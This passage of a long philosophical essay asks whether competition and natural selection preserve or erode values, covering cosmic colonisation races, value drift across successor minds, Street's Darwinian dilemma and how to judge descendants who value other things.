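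This would be transmission change, so it could happen without happy people having more children than others. Parents also have a better motive than most choosers, because they usually care how their children feel.

Pearce himself raises the powerful objection that many pregnancies are unplanned, and that billions of people might refuse to choose their children's genes for moral or religious reasons. He replies that people will eventually stop ageing. The Earth would then fill up, births would become rare and tightly controlled, and nobody would choose to have a child likely to be miserable. This would demand a lot of a future government. Pearce admits that people inclined to cheat and have extra children would then have an evolutionary advantage, at least for a while.

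He could have given a simpler answer about unplanned births. Children whose parents chose nothing still inherit their parents' genes, including any that their grandparents chose. If 30% of births raise the inherited level by one point and the rest leave it unchanged, the average still rises by 0.3 points per generation.

Communities that refuse to choose their children's genes are a bigger problem if they also have larger families. Suppose 90% of people choose genes and have 1.5 children per couple, while the other 10% refuse and have three. If the two groups don't mix, those who refuse will be 64% of the population after four generations. Most people would then have much the same moods as people today, even though every parent who chose genes chose them for happiness.

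Pearce's forecast also assumes that people keep their biological bodies. He sees no evidence that an ordinary computer is any more conscious than an abacus, and he doesn't think an upload, a digital copy of a person, would feel anything. If he is right but uploads are useful, the blissful descendants he predicts would have to compete with unfeeling copies that can double their numbers in a week. If uploads can feel, whoever owns the hardware might set their moods, and an owner has less reason than a parent to choose happiness over output.

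## Can agents compete at full strength and keep their values?

Gómez-Emilsson's altruist loses 2% a round by choosing the system that feels better over the one that works better. She could avoid this loss by using the more efficient system while rivals threaten her, then switching to the one that feels better when they no longer do. The AI researcher Paul Christiano has called a similar idea "strategy-stealing", in which agents with good aims copy whatever their ruthless rivals do and differ only in how they use what they win. If that works, competition doesn't remove anyone's values, though agents may have to wait a long time to act on them. The most detailed work on this idea concerns a race to settle the universe.

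### Colonists who burn everything for speed

Hanson (1998), in *Burning the Cosmic Commons*, wanted to know whether aliens could have spread through our part of space and left so many stars apparently unused. In his model, colonists land at an "oasis", such as a star, and build up machinery from what they find there. They then launch "seeds" towards other oases, and the cycle repeats. He makes these assumptions:

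- Colonists want different things, or their wants can change.
- Each colony acts on its own wants.
- Nobody can enforce ownership of an empty oasis, so whoever arrives first gets it.
- Nothing travels faster than light, and technology has stopped improving.
- The wave of colonists has been spreading for long enough that selection decides who is at the front.

Slower colonists fall behind and find that others have taken the good oases. Eventually the front consists only of colonists who travel at the highest average speed anyone can sustain. If each colony at the front founded two new ones on average, some colonists could give up part of that growth for extra speed and pull ahead. So the colonists at the front don't grow in number, and on average only one of the seeds each colony launches survives to found another.

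Colonists would also put enormous resources into protecting their seeds. Suppose one seed in a trillion survives a trip. If a tougher design halves the danger at every point along the way, one in a million survives, so it is worth using up to a million times as many resources on each seed.

Hanson compares the result to a wildfire that burns the kindling and leaves the thick trunks. Colonists who fall behind hurry to catch up rather than settle down to enjoy what remains, because they have inherited their ancestors' wants. He admits he has not carefully considered how those wants might drift, or whether slower colonists with other aims might follow and use what the first wave left.

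### Eudaimonians and Locusts

In 2012, Shulman answered this question by imagining a race between two neighbouring civilisations that start to spread at about the same time. The Eudaimonians want to fill star systems with people who lead rich, happy lives. The Locusts want only to expand as fast as possible. Shulman argued that the Eudaimonians would be almost exactly as competitive, because they could race at nearly full speed until they reached the most distant galaxies and only then start creating happy lives.

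Both sides would use probes that build copies of themselves from local materials. Such a probe needs a huge store of technical and astronomical data, and instructions to create welfare later might enlarge that store by one part in a billion. Since engines, fuel and shielding would weigh far more than the data, Shulman guessed that the instructions might slow the probe by only one part in a trillion. At that rate, the Eudaimonians would fall 0.01 light-years behind the Locusts over ten billion light-years, a lag of less than four days. Differences in the distances between stars, or a few meteorite impacts, would matter much more.

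The expansion of space ends the race before so small a lag can become decisive. Distant galaxies recede faster than near ones, and by the figures in *Space races* (Sandberg 2018), not even light leaving now could reach galaxies more than about 15 billion light-years away. In an endless universe that did not expand, the lag would grow to a trillion light-years after a trillion trillion light-years of travel, and the Locusts would surround the Eudaimonians and take nearly everything beyond.

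The instructions also have to survive copying, because a probe that lost them would work just as well and nothing would restore them. Computers can prevent most such errors by comparing several copies. If each of three copies has a one-in-a-million chance of being wrong at a given position, a majority vote is wrong there about three times in a trillion. With five copies, it is wrong about once in 100 quadrillion.

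The more generations the race takes, the more accurate the copying has to be. Hanson's colonists make short trips, so they go through many generations. Sandberg considers probes that fly directly to distant galaxies, or stop perhaps every 330 million light-years to refuel. The table shows what share of a lineage would still have its original goals after ten billion light-years if lost goals never returned. Settling the stars within each galaxy would take more generations.

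| Length of each trip | Generations | Goals intact if 1% of copies lose them | Goals intact if one copy in a billion loses them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 light-years | 1 billion | None | 37% |
| 330 million light-years | About 30 | 74% | Nearly all |

Locusts left behind by the race would keep looking for ways to help those in front, and might take apart a whole solar system to build a rocket with one chance in ten trillion of catching up. Such a gamble makes sense for Eudaimonians only if success would win them more than ten trillion solar systems, and there is less left to win as the universe fills up. Eudaimonians would have no reason to burn the last systems they reached, and could cut back on wasteful speed well before then.

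### What the race uses up

Shulman's figure of one part in a trillion covers what the Eudaimonians lose by having good intentions. It doesn't include whatever resources they would rather have saved for happy lives but have to use up to keep up with competitors.

Economists often model contests by giving each side a share of the prize equal to its share of total spending. Suppose the Eudaimonians and a rival each own 50 units of resources and compete for another 100. The table shows the Eudaimonians' best choice in a single, final round.

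| Rival | Eudaimonians spend | They win | They end with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monument builders who agree not to race | 0 | 50 | 100 |
| Monument builders, without an agreement | 25 | 50 | 75 |
| Locusts who spend all they have | 20.7 | 29.3 | 58.6 |

If the Eudaimonians matched the Locusts by spending all 50, they would win half of the prize but end with only 50. They do better by spending less, though this leaves the Locusts with most of the new territory. If more rounds follow, the Eudaimonians may have to spend more now to avoid losing later. They can avoid waste by agreeing to a slower race with monument builders, who also want something left at the end. Locusts would gain nothing from a slower race because they value the expansion itself.

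In the model, spending more always wins more, which may not be true in space. Sandberg imagines a civilisation that makes a fraction f of its matter into probes and turns the rest into energy to launch them. With perfect conversion, the probes travel at c√(1 − f²), where c is the speed of light. Burning half the matter gets them to 87% of light speed, burning 90% to 99.5%, and burning 99% to 99.995%.

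The last of these steps, though small, would save about five million years over a billion light-years, ignoring the expansion of space, but would leave a tenth as many probes. Dust may make the highest speeds useless, because a fast enough probe can't survive hitting a single grain. If so, neither side gains by burning more once both sides' probes travel as fast as dust allows, and the Locusts' willingness to burn everything helps them much less than in the model. Sandberg also finds that when each side can see the other's plans, the side with more resources at the start can get everywhere first. A small early lead might therefore matter more than either side's values.

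### Self-control, defence and suffering

Hanson replied to Shulman that the plan could work for colonists who held a large part of the frontier at the start, but would take a lot of foresight and self-control. They would have to race as hard as everyone else, and use an oasis for their own purposes only once it was too far behind the frontier to affect the race. Shulman answered that programming self-control into a probe is a different problem from finding a human with that much patience.

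Hanson (2008) had already described something similar in *The Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier*, noting that colonists could stay competitive while diverting a tiny fraction of the resources at oases far behind the front. A few settlers could stay there and gradually fill the region. Selection would act against this only weakly, so it would hardly determine what the settlers wanted. That gives the Eudaimonians a chance, along with anyone else whose colonists tend to leave settlers behind. Those who settle early can also take more of the empty oases nearby, so Eudaimonians who wait too long may find that others have filled the regions they passed through. Hanson estimated at least a 5% chance that his assumptions would fit at least 5% of our descendants in a million years.

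A reader of Shulman's essay objected that winners would have to defend what they had won. If attacking takes few resources, they may always need to put everything into weapons, leaving nothing for happy lives. Hanson expects the opposite, because sending an invasion between stars would take more resources than even a moderately developed oasis is worth. Sandberg adds that defenders could deter anyone who wanted their resources by being ready to destroy them before they were captured. Neither argument applies to an enemy that only wants to destroy the Eudaimonians, and Hanson allows that weapons able to destroy an oasis from a distance might require few resources.

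Shulman thought the Eudaimonians could adapt to such threats by using their resources quickly. Without enemies, they might wait trillions of years for the universe to cool, because the same energy can run more computation at lower temperatures. Under threat, they could run their happy lives at once, which would mean fewer of them but would still achieve part of what they had hoped for.

The same reader worried that the race could cause suffering on a vast scale if most probes failed and running out of energy felt something like starvation to them. Shulman replied that probes would consist mostly of engines, fuel and shielding, with little room for computing, while settled systems could devote far more resources to happy lives. The reader agreed that the scenario was probably less bleak than he had thought.

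This is a good answer for someone who adds up happiness and suffering. Gómez-Emilsson's altruist might run a system with a valence of −5 for a thousand rounds and then one with a valence of +5 for a million. If all the rounds are equally large, the good outweighs the bad by a thousand to one. But people who think it is wrong to make some minds suffer so that others can be happy later would reject the trade at any ratio.

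### When waiting works

The Eudaimonians can wait because they value a happy life in ten billion years as much as one today. Many things people value can't be postponed like this. A parent who puts off loving her child until she has beaten her competitors will miss the childhood. Someone who values honesty can't lie for a thousand years and claim to have only delayed being honest. People with such values have to act on them while they compete, so they bear the full competitive disadvantage in every round, as the singers did.

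Waiting also works only if competition eventually eases. In Bostrom's world of drudges, an upload might plan to work without rest until then and take up music afterward. But competition never eases as long as others can make copies whenever wages rise above subsistence. She and all her copies would therefore behave exactly like uploads who had never cared about music.

Assadi thinks a strong advantage for defenders could end the contest by letting each community live as it likes without fear of its neighbours. In about a hundred billion years, the expansion of space will put clusters of galaxies permanently out of one another's reach, which would protect them from each other but would not stop competition within a cluster.

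Even if the contest ends, the winners must still want what they set out to achieve. Assadi points out that human values change partly because people die and their successors disagree with them. AI systems need not die, and their owners could restore an earlier version of one whose goals had drifted. But error correction preserves only what someone has written down. A mind that learns for millions of years may come to interpret the same instructions differently, and one that designs a cleverer successor must work out whether that successor shares its aims.

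### The cost of faithful successors

An essay on the Effective Altruism Forum argues that this last difficulty could keep values tied to competition indefinitely, and gives this at least a 30% chance. An agent that insists on successors with exactly its own values has to check every new design. One that is happy for almost any successor to have power can skip the checks, try riskier designs and spread faster. The essay notes that some countries' colonies broke away and then became very influential, which extended their founders' reach. But an agent whose successors are nothing like it hasn't spread anything of its own, so the essay predicts that competition will favour some loyalty to one's original values, though less than the maximum.

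Suppose checking that each new design keeps the original goal reduces growth by 1% per design, and one in ten unchecked designs loses the goal. After 20 designs, a lineage that checks is 82% as large as one that doesn't, but only 12% of the unchecked lineage still has the goal, so checking is better for anyone who cares about it. After 500 designs, the lineage that checks is less than 1% as large as the other. Agents that check keep their values in both cases, but they keep much influence only if the competition is short.

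If the author is right, plans to build an AI that first wins every competition and then serves human values will fail. The author also sees a benefit, because the same pressure would weed out fanatical minds with a single fixed goal. An AI that wanted to turn everything into paperclips, the standard example, would also have to make sure that its successors cared about paperclips. The author guesses that a future run by the less rigid minds that won would be about a tenth as good as one run by humans. People could improve on that by creating successors whose flourishing they would welcome, such as uploads.

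This is only limited comfort. Competition might eliminate the Eudaimonians first, because a concern for rich and happy lives may be harder to check than a goal as simple as making paperclips. It also wouldn't eliminate the Locusts, who accept any successor that expands quickly.

### Whether competition produces values

Millidge (2025), in *Transcript of Beren Millidge’s Keynote at The Post-AGI Workshop*, is more hopeful about values that stay tied to competition. He argues that competition produced kindness, friendship and curiosity, so it may produce them again among AI systems. Groups that cooperate can beat individuals who don't, and anger and envy help keep members from cheating. He also doubts that one type would replace all the others. Plankton compete fiercely in an ocean that looks much the same everywhere, yet they remain diverse, partly because when one type becomes common, others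 benefit from specialising in beating it.

Millidge thinks cooperative values need particular conditions. Agents must have roughly equal power, gain from trading, remember how others have behaved, and be able to communicate and punish cheats. They must also be unable to calculate the best move every time. People follow a rule such as "don't steal" partly because they can't work out when stealing would benefit them. He grants that AI systems might be clever enough to do without such rules, or might read one another's minds so well that cheating became impossible and the values that guard against it disappeared.

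A commenter in *when does competition lead to recognisable values* argues that an agent that understands strategy well enough can work out that it should act like a friend, or explore as a curious person would, without caring about friendship or discovery. The commenter wants real friendship to exist in the distant future, not just behaviour that imitates it. Rewarding cooperation preserves real friendship only while caring about someone takes less effort than calculating how to cooperate, or works more reliably, as may have been the case for our ancestors.

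## Can selection track what is valuable?

Selection has always favoured traits for their effect on copying, so it keeps what is valuable only where the more valuable types also tend to leave more copies. Friendship among AI systems, for example, might survive for as long as it helped them compete.

Let v be how valuable a type is, on whatever view of value one holds, and let w be its fitness. By the Price equation, selection changes the average of v by Cov(w, v)/w̄, where w̄ is average fitness. Selection therefore raises average value only when more valuable types tend to be fitter. A change in the environment can reverse the sign of this covariance without making anything more or less valuable.

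Human babies need years of care, so parents who love their children tend to raise more of them, whereas a cod lays millions of eggs and leaves. But if machines later learned to keep every child alive, indifferent parents who had six children would have more surviving children than loving parents who had four.

| | Loving parents raise | Indifferent parents raise | Loving share of next generation, from 50% |
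|---|---|---|---|
| Children need devoted care | 3 of 4 | 2 of 6 | 60% |
| Machines keep every child alive | 4 of 4 | 6 of 6 | 40% |

The taste for sugar once helped people survive lean times. Cheap sugar now makes people ill, but mostly after they have had their children, so it harms them much more than it lowers their fitness. *Have we really forsaken natural selection?*, a blog post, argues that urges suited to 200,000 BC still serve reproduction "staggeringly well", citing how far humans have spread. If so, selection would probably do little to weaken the craving, however much people would like it to.

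In *Is Biology a Normative Science?*, the philosopher Colin McGinn imagines a species in which some members lose consciousness at a certain age and put the resources they save into reproduction. A biologist would have to call these members a great success, even though they had lost whatever made their lives worth living.

Even where value and fitness go together, selection may not be tracking value. A flood that happens to spare a gallery's best paintings isn't tracking quality, as an art dealer who keeps the best ones is. Selection kept parental love because that love kept children alive, and a joyless compulsion to feed them might have done as well. Selection could track value in one indirect way. If some creatures can recognise what is valuable and act on it, then value itself affects what they protect, teach and copy. So it matters whether selection could have produced creatures with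 that ability.

### Street's dilemma

The philosopher Sharon Street (2006), in *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value*, argues that realists have no good account of how it could have done so. Her target is the view that some things are valuable whatever anyone's attitudes are, even after reflection. Her argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Natural selection has had an enormous influence on people's evaluative attitudes, such as their desires and their judgements about what is good.
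2. Realists must say either that this influence had no relation to the truth about value or that it had some relation.
3. If it had none, it would be an extraordinary coincidence if most of our judgements were true.
4. If it had some, selection must have favoured ancestors who could grasp the truth about value, which is a poor scientific explanation.
5. So realists must either doubt most of what they believe about value or accept a poor explanation of it.

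To support the first premise, Street points out that people across many cultures think that survival is worth pursuing, that they owe more to their own children than to strangers, and that they should return favours. People could in principle believe the opposite, but creatures who did would have left few descendants. Chimpanzees also seem inclined to help those who have groomed them or shared food with them.

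Street argues that selection gave our ancestors unreflective inclinations, which influenced the judgements people made once they had language. She doesn't claim that genes determine anyone's moral beliefs. Male lions often kill cubs they did not father, and the mothers soon mate with those males. Street thinks that if we had evolved to live like that, our considered morality would be different too. She admits that such claims about prehistory are partly speculative.

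She compares the coincidence in the third premise to setting out for Bermuda and letting the wind and tides set the boat's course. The boat might arrive, but only by luck. Suppose there are twenty basic yes-or-no questions about value, and selection settled each one as if by tossing a coin. The chance of getting at least eighteen right would be about one in 5,000.

A realist who takes the other option can say that humans evolved to respond to reasons, as cheetahs evolved to run fast. Street calls this the tracking account. On her rival "adaptive link" account, a value judgement connects a situation with a response that helped our ancestors reproduce, somewhat as a reflex pulls a hand away from a hot surface. Parents who judged that they should feed their children fed them, and so left more descendants, whether or not the judgement was true.

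Street gives three reasons to prefer her account. It doesn't require independent truths about value. It shows how the judgements helped people reproduce, whereas the tracking account has to explain why knowing a moral truth would do so. It also explains more, including inclinations that many people now reject, such as treating outsiders worse than members of one's own group. The tracking account can't explain this inclination as a response to a moral truth.

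Eyesight differs from moral judgment. As Dogramaci writes in *Evolutionary Explanations of Our Reliability*, our ancestors would not have lasted long if they couldn't see crocodiles in the river. Biologists have to mention real crocodiles to explain why seeing them was useful, but moral truths pose no such physical danger.

Some philosophers still defend the tracking account. Artiga (2015) argues in *Rescuing Tracking Theories of Morality* that the three main objections to it fail. David Copp proposes that moral truths are facts about which rules would let a society survive, cooperate and stay at peace. If so, selection for getting along with others would have moved people roughly towards moral truth. Street replied that Copp finds his theory plausible because he has an evolved human mind. Philosophers descended from lions might prefer a theory that suited lions, and find that it matched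 their moral beliefs just as well. The match between Copp's theory and our beliefs is therefore weak evidence that he is right, though Street's reply doesn't show that he is wrong.

### Starting from the goodness of survival

Enoch (2010), in *The epistemological challenge to metanormative realism*, treats the problem as one of explaining why our beliefs about value correlate with the truth. Two clocks can agree without affecting each other if the same person set both. Similarly, our beliefs about value could match the truth if a third factor connected them, and Enoch suggests that this factor is survival.

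Selection pushed our ancestors towards beliefs that helped them survive and reproduce. If survival is at least somewhat good, many of those beliefs will be true. For example, believing that one should feed one's children helps them survive, and the belief is true because their survival is good. People can then improve on these early beliefs by removing inconsistencies and arbitrary distinctions. On this account, the answers to many of the twenty questions depend on whether survival is good, so they are not independent of each other as coin tosses are.

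But selection would have led us to believe that survival is good whether or not it was true. Enoch's defenders can answer that nobody can check eyesight without looking at something. Eyesight can fail such a check, though, as when a stick in water looks bent but feels straight. It is hard to see how any species could fail Enoch's test. Rational lions could assume that a male's own cubs matter most, observe that selection had led them to believe it, and conclude that their moral sense was reliable. Enoch shows how realists could avoid an unexplained coincidence if survival is good, but someone who doubts that survival is good has no new reason to believe it.

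The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Morality and Evolutionary Biology* adds that such accounts oversimplify what selection favours. A male redback spider often lets the female eat him while they mate, which can increase the number of eggs he fertilises. So for Enoch's link to hold in general, passing on genes would have to be good, not just surviving.

Even if copying has been good so far, it may not remain good. Suppose Bostrom's unfeeling modules came to have beliefs about value. Selection would favour beliefs that helped the modules spread, even if their spreading had no value. Conscious drudges might likewise come to believe that rest is shameful because that belief helped them spread. Enoch's argument could therefore justify some trust in our current moral sense without justifying any in the moral sense that further selection would produce.

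### What reflection can correct

In *Debunking evolutionary debunking of ethical realism*, William FitzPatrick (2015) rejects Street's first premise in the strong form she needs. He grants that selection influenced some moral beliefs, but argues that science doesn't show that selection explains nearly all of them. People understand quantum theory, though understanding it didn't help their ancestors have more children. They trained abilities that had evolved for other purposes and used them to make new discoveries. FitzPatrick thinks people can discover moral truths in the same way.

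His Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry gives the example of someone who believes that human trafficking is wrong because of the suffering it causes and the rights it violates. If the suffering and the rights violations do make it wrong, she believes it is wrong because she has recognised that it is. Anyone who says that selection must be the whole explanation is assuming that realism is false.

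Street had anticipated an appeal to reflection. She argues that people can judge some of their values only by using others, so if selection has distorted all of them, people are reflecting with "contaminated" tools. McKay (2023), in *Can Rational Reflection Save Moral Knowledge from Debunking?*, compares this to a scientist whose assistants have given him inaccurate data, which he can't make accurate by thinking carefully about them. FitzPatrick answers that many moral intuitions may come from people's more recent encounters with value. McKay asks how anyone could recognise such an encounter without already having some idea of what is valuable. People might recognise it through their emotions, but those evolved too.

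Reflection can reveal errors that make our values conflict, but not an error that all of them share. Similarly, if ten bathroom scales are each wrong by a different random amount, their readings will differ, and the average will be close to a person's true weight. If all ten read five kilos too heavy, they will agree with one another, and the average will also be five kilos too heavy.

Noticing a conflict between our values may not show us which side is right. Selection seems to have given people both sympathy for those who suffer and suspicion of strangers. Someone who notices this conflict could become consistent by caring more about strangers or by caring less about suffering. Most of us would say the first is better, but we would be relying on our sympathy to judge.

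The philosopher Russ Shafer-Landau suggests starting from beliefs that natural selection would not have favoured, such as the belief that all people have equal moral value. McKay replies that cultures undergo selection too. A society that judges people by their competence instead of their class may grow richer, and the belief that contraception is wrong may spread because its holders have larger families. Neither belief has to be true to spread. McKay thinks beliefs that no kind of selection explains are probably random. He believes in God and thinks realists do best to say that God made our moral sense reliable.

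This reply shows less than McKay needs. The belief that germs cause disease also helped people survive and societies prosper, but doctors accepted it because of the evidence. A moral belief might likewise spread because it is useful, even if many people hold it for good reasons. Realists and their critics disagree about whether there are such reasons in morality, and a history of how a belief spread can't settle that disagreement.

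Shafer-Landau and Terence Cuneo also propose that some moral truths follow from the concepts involved, so that anyone who understands what cruelty is can know that it is wrong. McKay compares this to knowing that mermaids have tails, which doesn't tell us whether mermaids exist. If "cruelty" means a kind of wrongful harm, we still need to know whether any harm is wrongful.

### Whether the doubt spreads to other beliefs

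The Harvard seminar handout *Epistemic Companions-in-Guilt and Street’s Darwinian Dilemma* (2011) sets out another common reply, that Street's argument would prove too much. Selection influenced our judgements about what to believe as well as about what to do, so if her argument refutes realism about reasons for action, it should also refute realism about reasons for belief. But someone who sees smoke pouring from a house seems to have a reason to believe that it is on fire, whatever her attitudes are. A related worry is that the argument defeats itself, since we need to trust our standards of evidence to believe in evolution.

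Street accepts that her argument can probably be extended to reasons for belief, but denies that it threatens beliefs about fires or predators. This is a good answer for those beliefs. People whose standards of evidence led them to overlook fires would often have died, so selection favoured standards that gave true beliefs about such dangers. But a tribe that wrongly despises its neighbours may thrive. Physicists have gone far beyond what our ancestors needed to know, but they can test their theories, because a radio built on a false theory of electricity probably won't work.

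Philosophy, including Street's argument, has no tests as good as these, so her argument casts some doubt on itself. It casts more doubt on our beliefs about value, because those beliefs had obvious effects on survival and reproduction that selection could act on, and nobody has found an experiment that would reveal errors in them.

### Pleasure and pain

Hedonists, who hold that only pleasure is good in itself and only pain is bad in itself, can say that we don't need to infer the badness of pain. Gómez-Emilsson, in *Thoughts on the ‘Is-Ought Problem’ from a Qualia Realist Point of View*, calls the value of an experience "self-intimating", meaning it reveals itself to whoever has the experience. Someone with kidney stones feels directly that the pain is bad, rather than working it out from a neutral sensation. If Gómez-Emilsson is right, selection didn't have to give us a special ability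 to detect the badness of pain, because feeling pain is enough.

Street replies with a second dilemma, about whether disliking a sensation is part of what makes it pain. If it isn't, a patient with a broken leg could take a drug that made him enjoy the same sensation he used to hate, and a realist would have to say that the sensation was still bad for him, which is implausible. If dislike is part of pain, then pain is bad at least partly because the creature that feels it dislikes it, so its badness isn't independent of attitudes.

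A hedonist can accept the second option without giving up much. A dog's dislike of pain is not an opinion, and its pain could be bad whatever anyone believed about it. Street would not call this realism, because she counts the dog's dislike as an attitude. Others would, because argument and social pressure could not make the dog's pain harmless. The disagreement is partly about what "realism" means, and either way people would have something to discover.

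But while a person may learn from her own pain that pain is bad for her, she doesn't learn from it that a stranger's pain gives her a reason to help, or that only pleasure and pain matter. Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer argue that selection explains away people's belief in special duties to family and friends, while reason supports equal concern for everyone. But according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, selection could explain equal concern too. In small bands, where nearly everyone nearby was a useful partner, it could have produced indiscriminate sympathy, which people now extend to the whole world. Gómez-Emilsson avoids the problem by claiming that we are all one consciousness, so a stranger's pain is in a sense our own, but few philosophers accept that.

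If hedonism is true and William James was right that feelings affect behaviour, then selection has acted on something valuable in itself. This may be as close as selection comes to tracking value. It doesn't follow that selection increases value, because it has favoured pain as well as pleasure, whenever either led to more offspring.

Gómez-Emilsson imagines a future superintelligence that could have any kind of experience and rank experiences by comparing them directly. It might know far more about value than any human does. But if only experience reveals value, and selection produced minds that felt nothing, those minds could not discover that experience was worth keeping.

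### Whether intelligent minds would agree

If reason can find moral truth, intelligent minds with very different histories should tend to reach the same conclusions. Charles Darwin doubted this. He wrote in 1871 that if people were raised exactly as hive bees are, unmarried women would "think it a sacred duty to kill their brothers".

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies that truly rational bees would also reflect. Some might ask whether they had good reason to do everything evolution had disposed them to do, and their conclusions might overlap with ours. But overlap would not show that both species had found the truth. Bees and humans who traded with each other would both benefit from keeping promises, so both might come to value honesty even if there were no moral truths. Agreement on something that benefited neither species would be better evidence of moral truth.

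*Evolutionary debunking arguments in ethics*, an Oxford thesis, rejects the usual arguments against moral knowledge but defends one based on the accidents of our ancestry. If bees were as rational as we are, and disagreed with us about morality only because their ancestors had lived differently, the disagreement would be troubling for moral realists. They would need some reason to think that our ancestry, rather than the bees', happened to lead to true moral beliefs.

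The two species might not even disagree about the facts. In *Good as Usual* (2025), the philosopher Timothy Williamson discusses communities that use different basic evaluative terms. Each may speak truly in its own language, though they can still dispute whose terms mark the more natural distinction. Clarke-Doane (2026), in *Comments on Williamson’s Good as Usual*, replies that ethics differs from science because we use conclusions about what is good to decide what to do. Suppose humans call an act "good" and bees call it "bee-bad", and both are right. They could agree on every such description and still not know whether to spare the brothers.

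Even if every intelligent mind could find moral truth, selection for intelligence would help only if finding it changed how those minds acted. Suppose it does make them act morally, but acting morally lowers the number of copies a mind leaves from 2.0 to 1.9, as singing did. Morality can still persist if, in each round, enough of the amoral minds' copies find the truth and start acting on it.

As with singing, a new type whose copies never respond to moral reasons could undo this if it was just as clever. But if ignoring moral reasons made it worse at reasoning in general, so that it left 8% fewer copies, it would leave 1.84 copies compared with the moral minds' 1.9 and die out. Selection for intelligence would therefore protect morality only if any mind that stopped responding to moral reasons would lose more than it gained.

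Street and McKay both doubt that reason could find independent moral truths by itself, for the reasons already given. Bostrom's "orthogonality thesis" holds that almost any level of intelligence could in principle go with almost any final goal. A mind can learn that something causes suffering, and even that people call it wrong, without wanting to prevent it. Kantian philosophers answer that a fully rational agent who sees that she ought to do something is at least somewhat motivated to do it. They could be right about what full rationality requires, but competition favors the abilities that lead to more copies, so a mind that was brilliant at engineering and indifferent to ethics might win without being fully rational in the Kantian sense.

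Circumstances may also affect which moral conclusions people reach. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes Allen Buchanan and Russell Powell's theory that humans evolved to be tribal when outsiders seem threatening and more inclusive when they don't. On this theory, people can make moral progress without changing human nature, but they can also lose that progress. If concern for strangers is part of moral truth, it would be harder to discover in a crowded future where everyone competed for subsistence.

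### If there is nothing independent to track

Street's own answer is constructivism. In the version she sketches, what people have reason to do depends on what they would judge after testing all their values against one another. Street writes that "before life began, nothing was valuable." Creatures that valued certain things tended to survive, and those things became valuable because creatures valued them. So it is no coincidence that broken bones are bad and that people think they are. People can still make mistakes. A man who despises outsiders is wrong to do so if he would give up his contempt after testing it against the rest of his values.

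Critics doubt that this avoids the problem. Tropman (2014), in *Evolutionary debunking arguments*, argues that constructivism gains no advantage from such arguments and may make moral knowledge harder to explain. FitzPatrick points out that natural selection did not track what people would accept on reflection any more than it tracked independent moral truths. Street's view still has one advantage. According to constructivism, a person who examines her own values is examining what makes moral judgements true for her, whereas if realism is correct, her values might have nothing to do with the truth.

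A critic could also say that Street must have relied on her evolved values to arrive at constructivism. She answers by imagining an alien who values entirely different things, considers the same arguments, and reaches the same theory. This reply works if the alien shares our standards of evidence, which she says she assumes.

Constructivists think there is no independent truth about value, so selection can't lead a whole population away from one. On this view, as selection changed what our descendants cared about, it would also change what was valuable for them. If Bostrom's drudges still approved of endless work after full reflection, they would not be mistaken by their own standards, though people today might be appalled. Unfeeling modules that valued nothing would have no standards, and once they had replaced everyone else, nothing would be valuable to anyone then alive.

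## If our descendants value other things, has anything been lost?

A descendant who approves of endless drudgery and a person today who is appalled by it would judge the same world differently. We need a standard to say whether that world has lost anything, but people who study the far future often don't state theirs. Danaher notes in *Axiological Futurism* that many of them expect technology to change enormously but human values to change very little.

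We could judge by what people value today. Sotala does this in *Technology will destroy human nature*, which lists things people do in cultures all over the world, such as joking, making music, mourning and welcoming guests. He expects most people to want to keep at least some of them. But people today also value bad things. In *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment*, Dale and Saad doubt that even AI systems should simply serve human preferences, since some humans are sadists.

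We could judge instead by what people would value on reflection. Yudkowsky comes close to this in *Value is Fragile*, where he wants the future to inherit people's morals and also their "metamorals", which seems to mean the standards by which they criticise and revise their own values.

We could also let our descendants judge. A reader of Sotala's essay suggested that whatever people evolve into might be "way cooler, from the perspective of future-us", and asked why anyone should favor the present.

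We could instead look for a standard that doesn't depend on what either generation thinks. In *The Abolition of Man* (1943), which the philosopher Joe Carlsmith examines in an essay, the writer C. S. Lewis argued that cultures everywhere had recognised the same moral law, and that it binds teachers and pupils alike. Utilitarians also apply one test to every generation. As *Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs* explains, a being matters to them if it is conscious or, on some versions, if it has preferences, whatever its species.

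Three imaginary futures show how much the choice matters. In one, nobody is conscious. In another, everyone is content and wants only to make more copies of themselves. In the third, strange minds lead rich lives that we could barely understand.

| Judged by | No one is conscious | Contented agents want only copies | Strange minds lead rich lives |
|---|---|---|---|
| What people value today | A terrible loss | Mostly a loss, because love and music are gone or are only tools | Partly a loss, because much that people cherish is gone |
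| What people would value on reflection | Almost certainly a loss | A loss, unless people would conclude that contentment is enough | Probably no loss, and perhaps a gain |
| What the descendants value | No answer, if no one cares about anything | A success, as long as their numbers grow | No loss, if they approve of their lives |
| A standard independent of both | A loss, if value requires experience | Good if only pleasure matters, poor if friendship matters in itself | Good, if their lives really are rich |

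Our descendants' opinion of their world can't be the only one that counts, because any world whose inhabitants liked it would then be judged good. If they all enjoyed torturing animals, they would see nothing wrong with their world. And if none of them were conscious, there might be no one to have an opinion at all.

### What our ancestors would have said

The best argument for tolerating different values in our descendants is that our ancestors would have disliked many of ours. Danaher points out that for most of history, most societies treated slaves and women as morally inferior to free men. Many people then would have found today's ideas of equality absurd or offensive. Even now, people disagree about basic values. Buddhist communities tend to play down the individual self and righteous anger, while Western liberals think highly of both.

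Hanson argues in *AI Fear Is Mostly Fear of Future* that if people in the past had understood the changes that were coming, they would probably have voted against most of them. He thinks progress has depended partly on their ignorance. He also expects values to change much faster from now on. Cultures have changed roughly as fast as technology and the economy, both of which he thinks could speed up more than fiftyfold within about a century. At fifty times today's pace, a decade would bring as much change as five hundred years do now, so people might find their grandchildren as foreign as they would find someone from the 1520s.

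Hanson doesn't find this alarming. He writes in *On Evolved Values* that he has "long gotten used to the idea that our distant descendants will be weird". In Quillette he imagines someone who wants to forbid space travel because people in space would one day outnumber people on Earth. Hanson thinks this is a mistake, since the people in space would be our descendants too, and he says the same of artificial minds. Conitzer makes a related point with a story about humans who must serve ants' interests and never develop science.

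These arguments show that what people value today is a poor standard by itself, but not that whatever comes next will be good. We are glad that our ancestors didn't get their way, but we would probably be glad of whatever values we had grown up with. Schwitzgebel (2025) explains in *Does the Arc of History Bend Toward Justice?* that a sceptic can say people who accept the values of their time will naturally think those values better than earlier ones.

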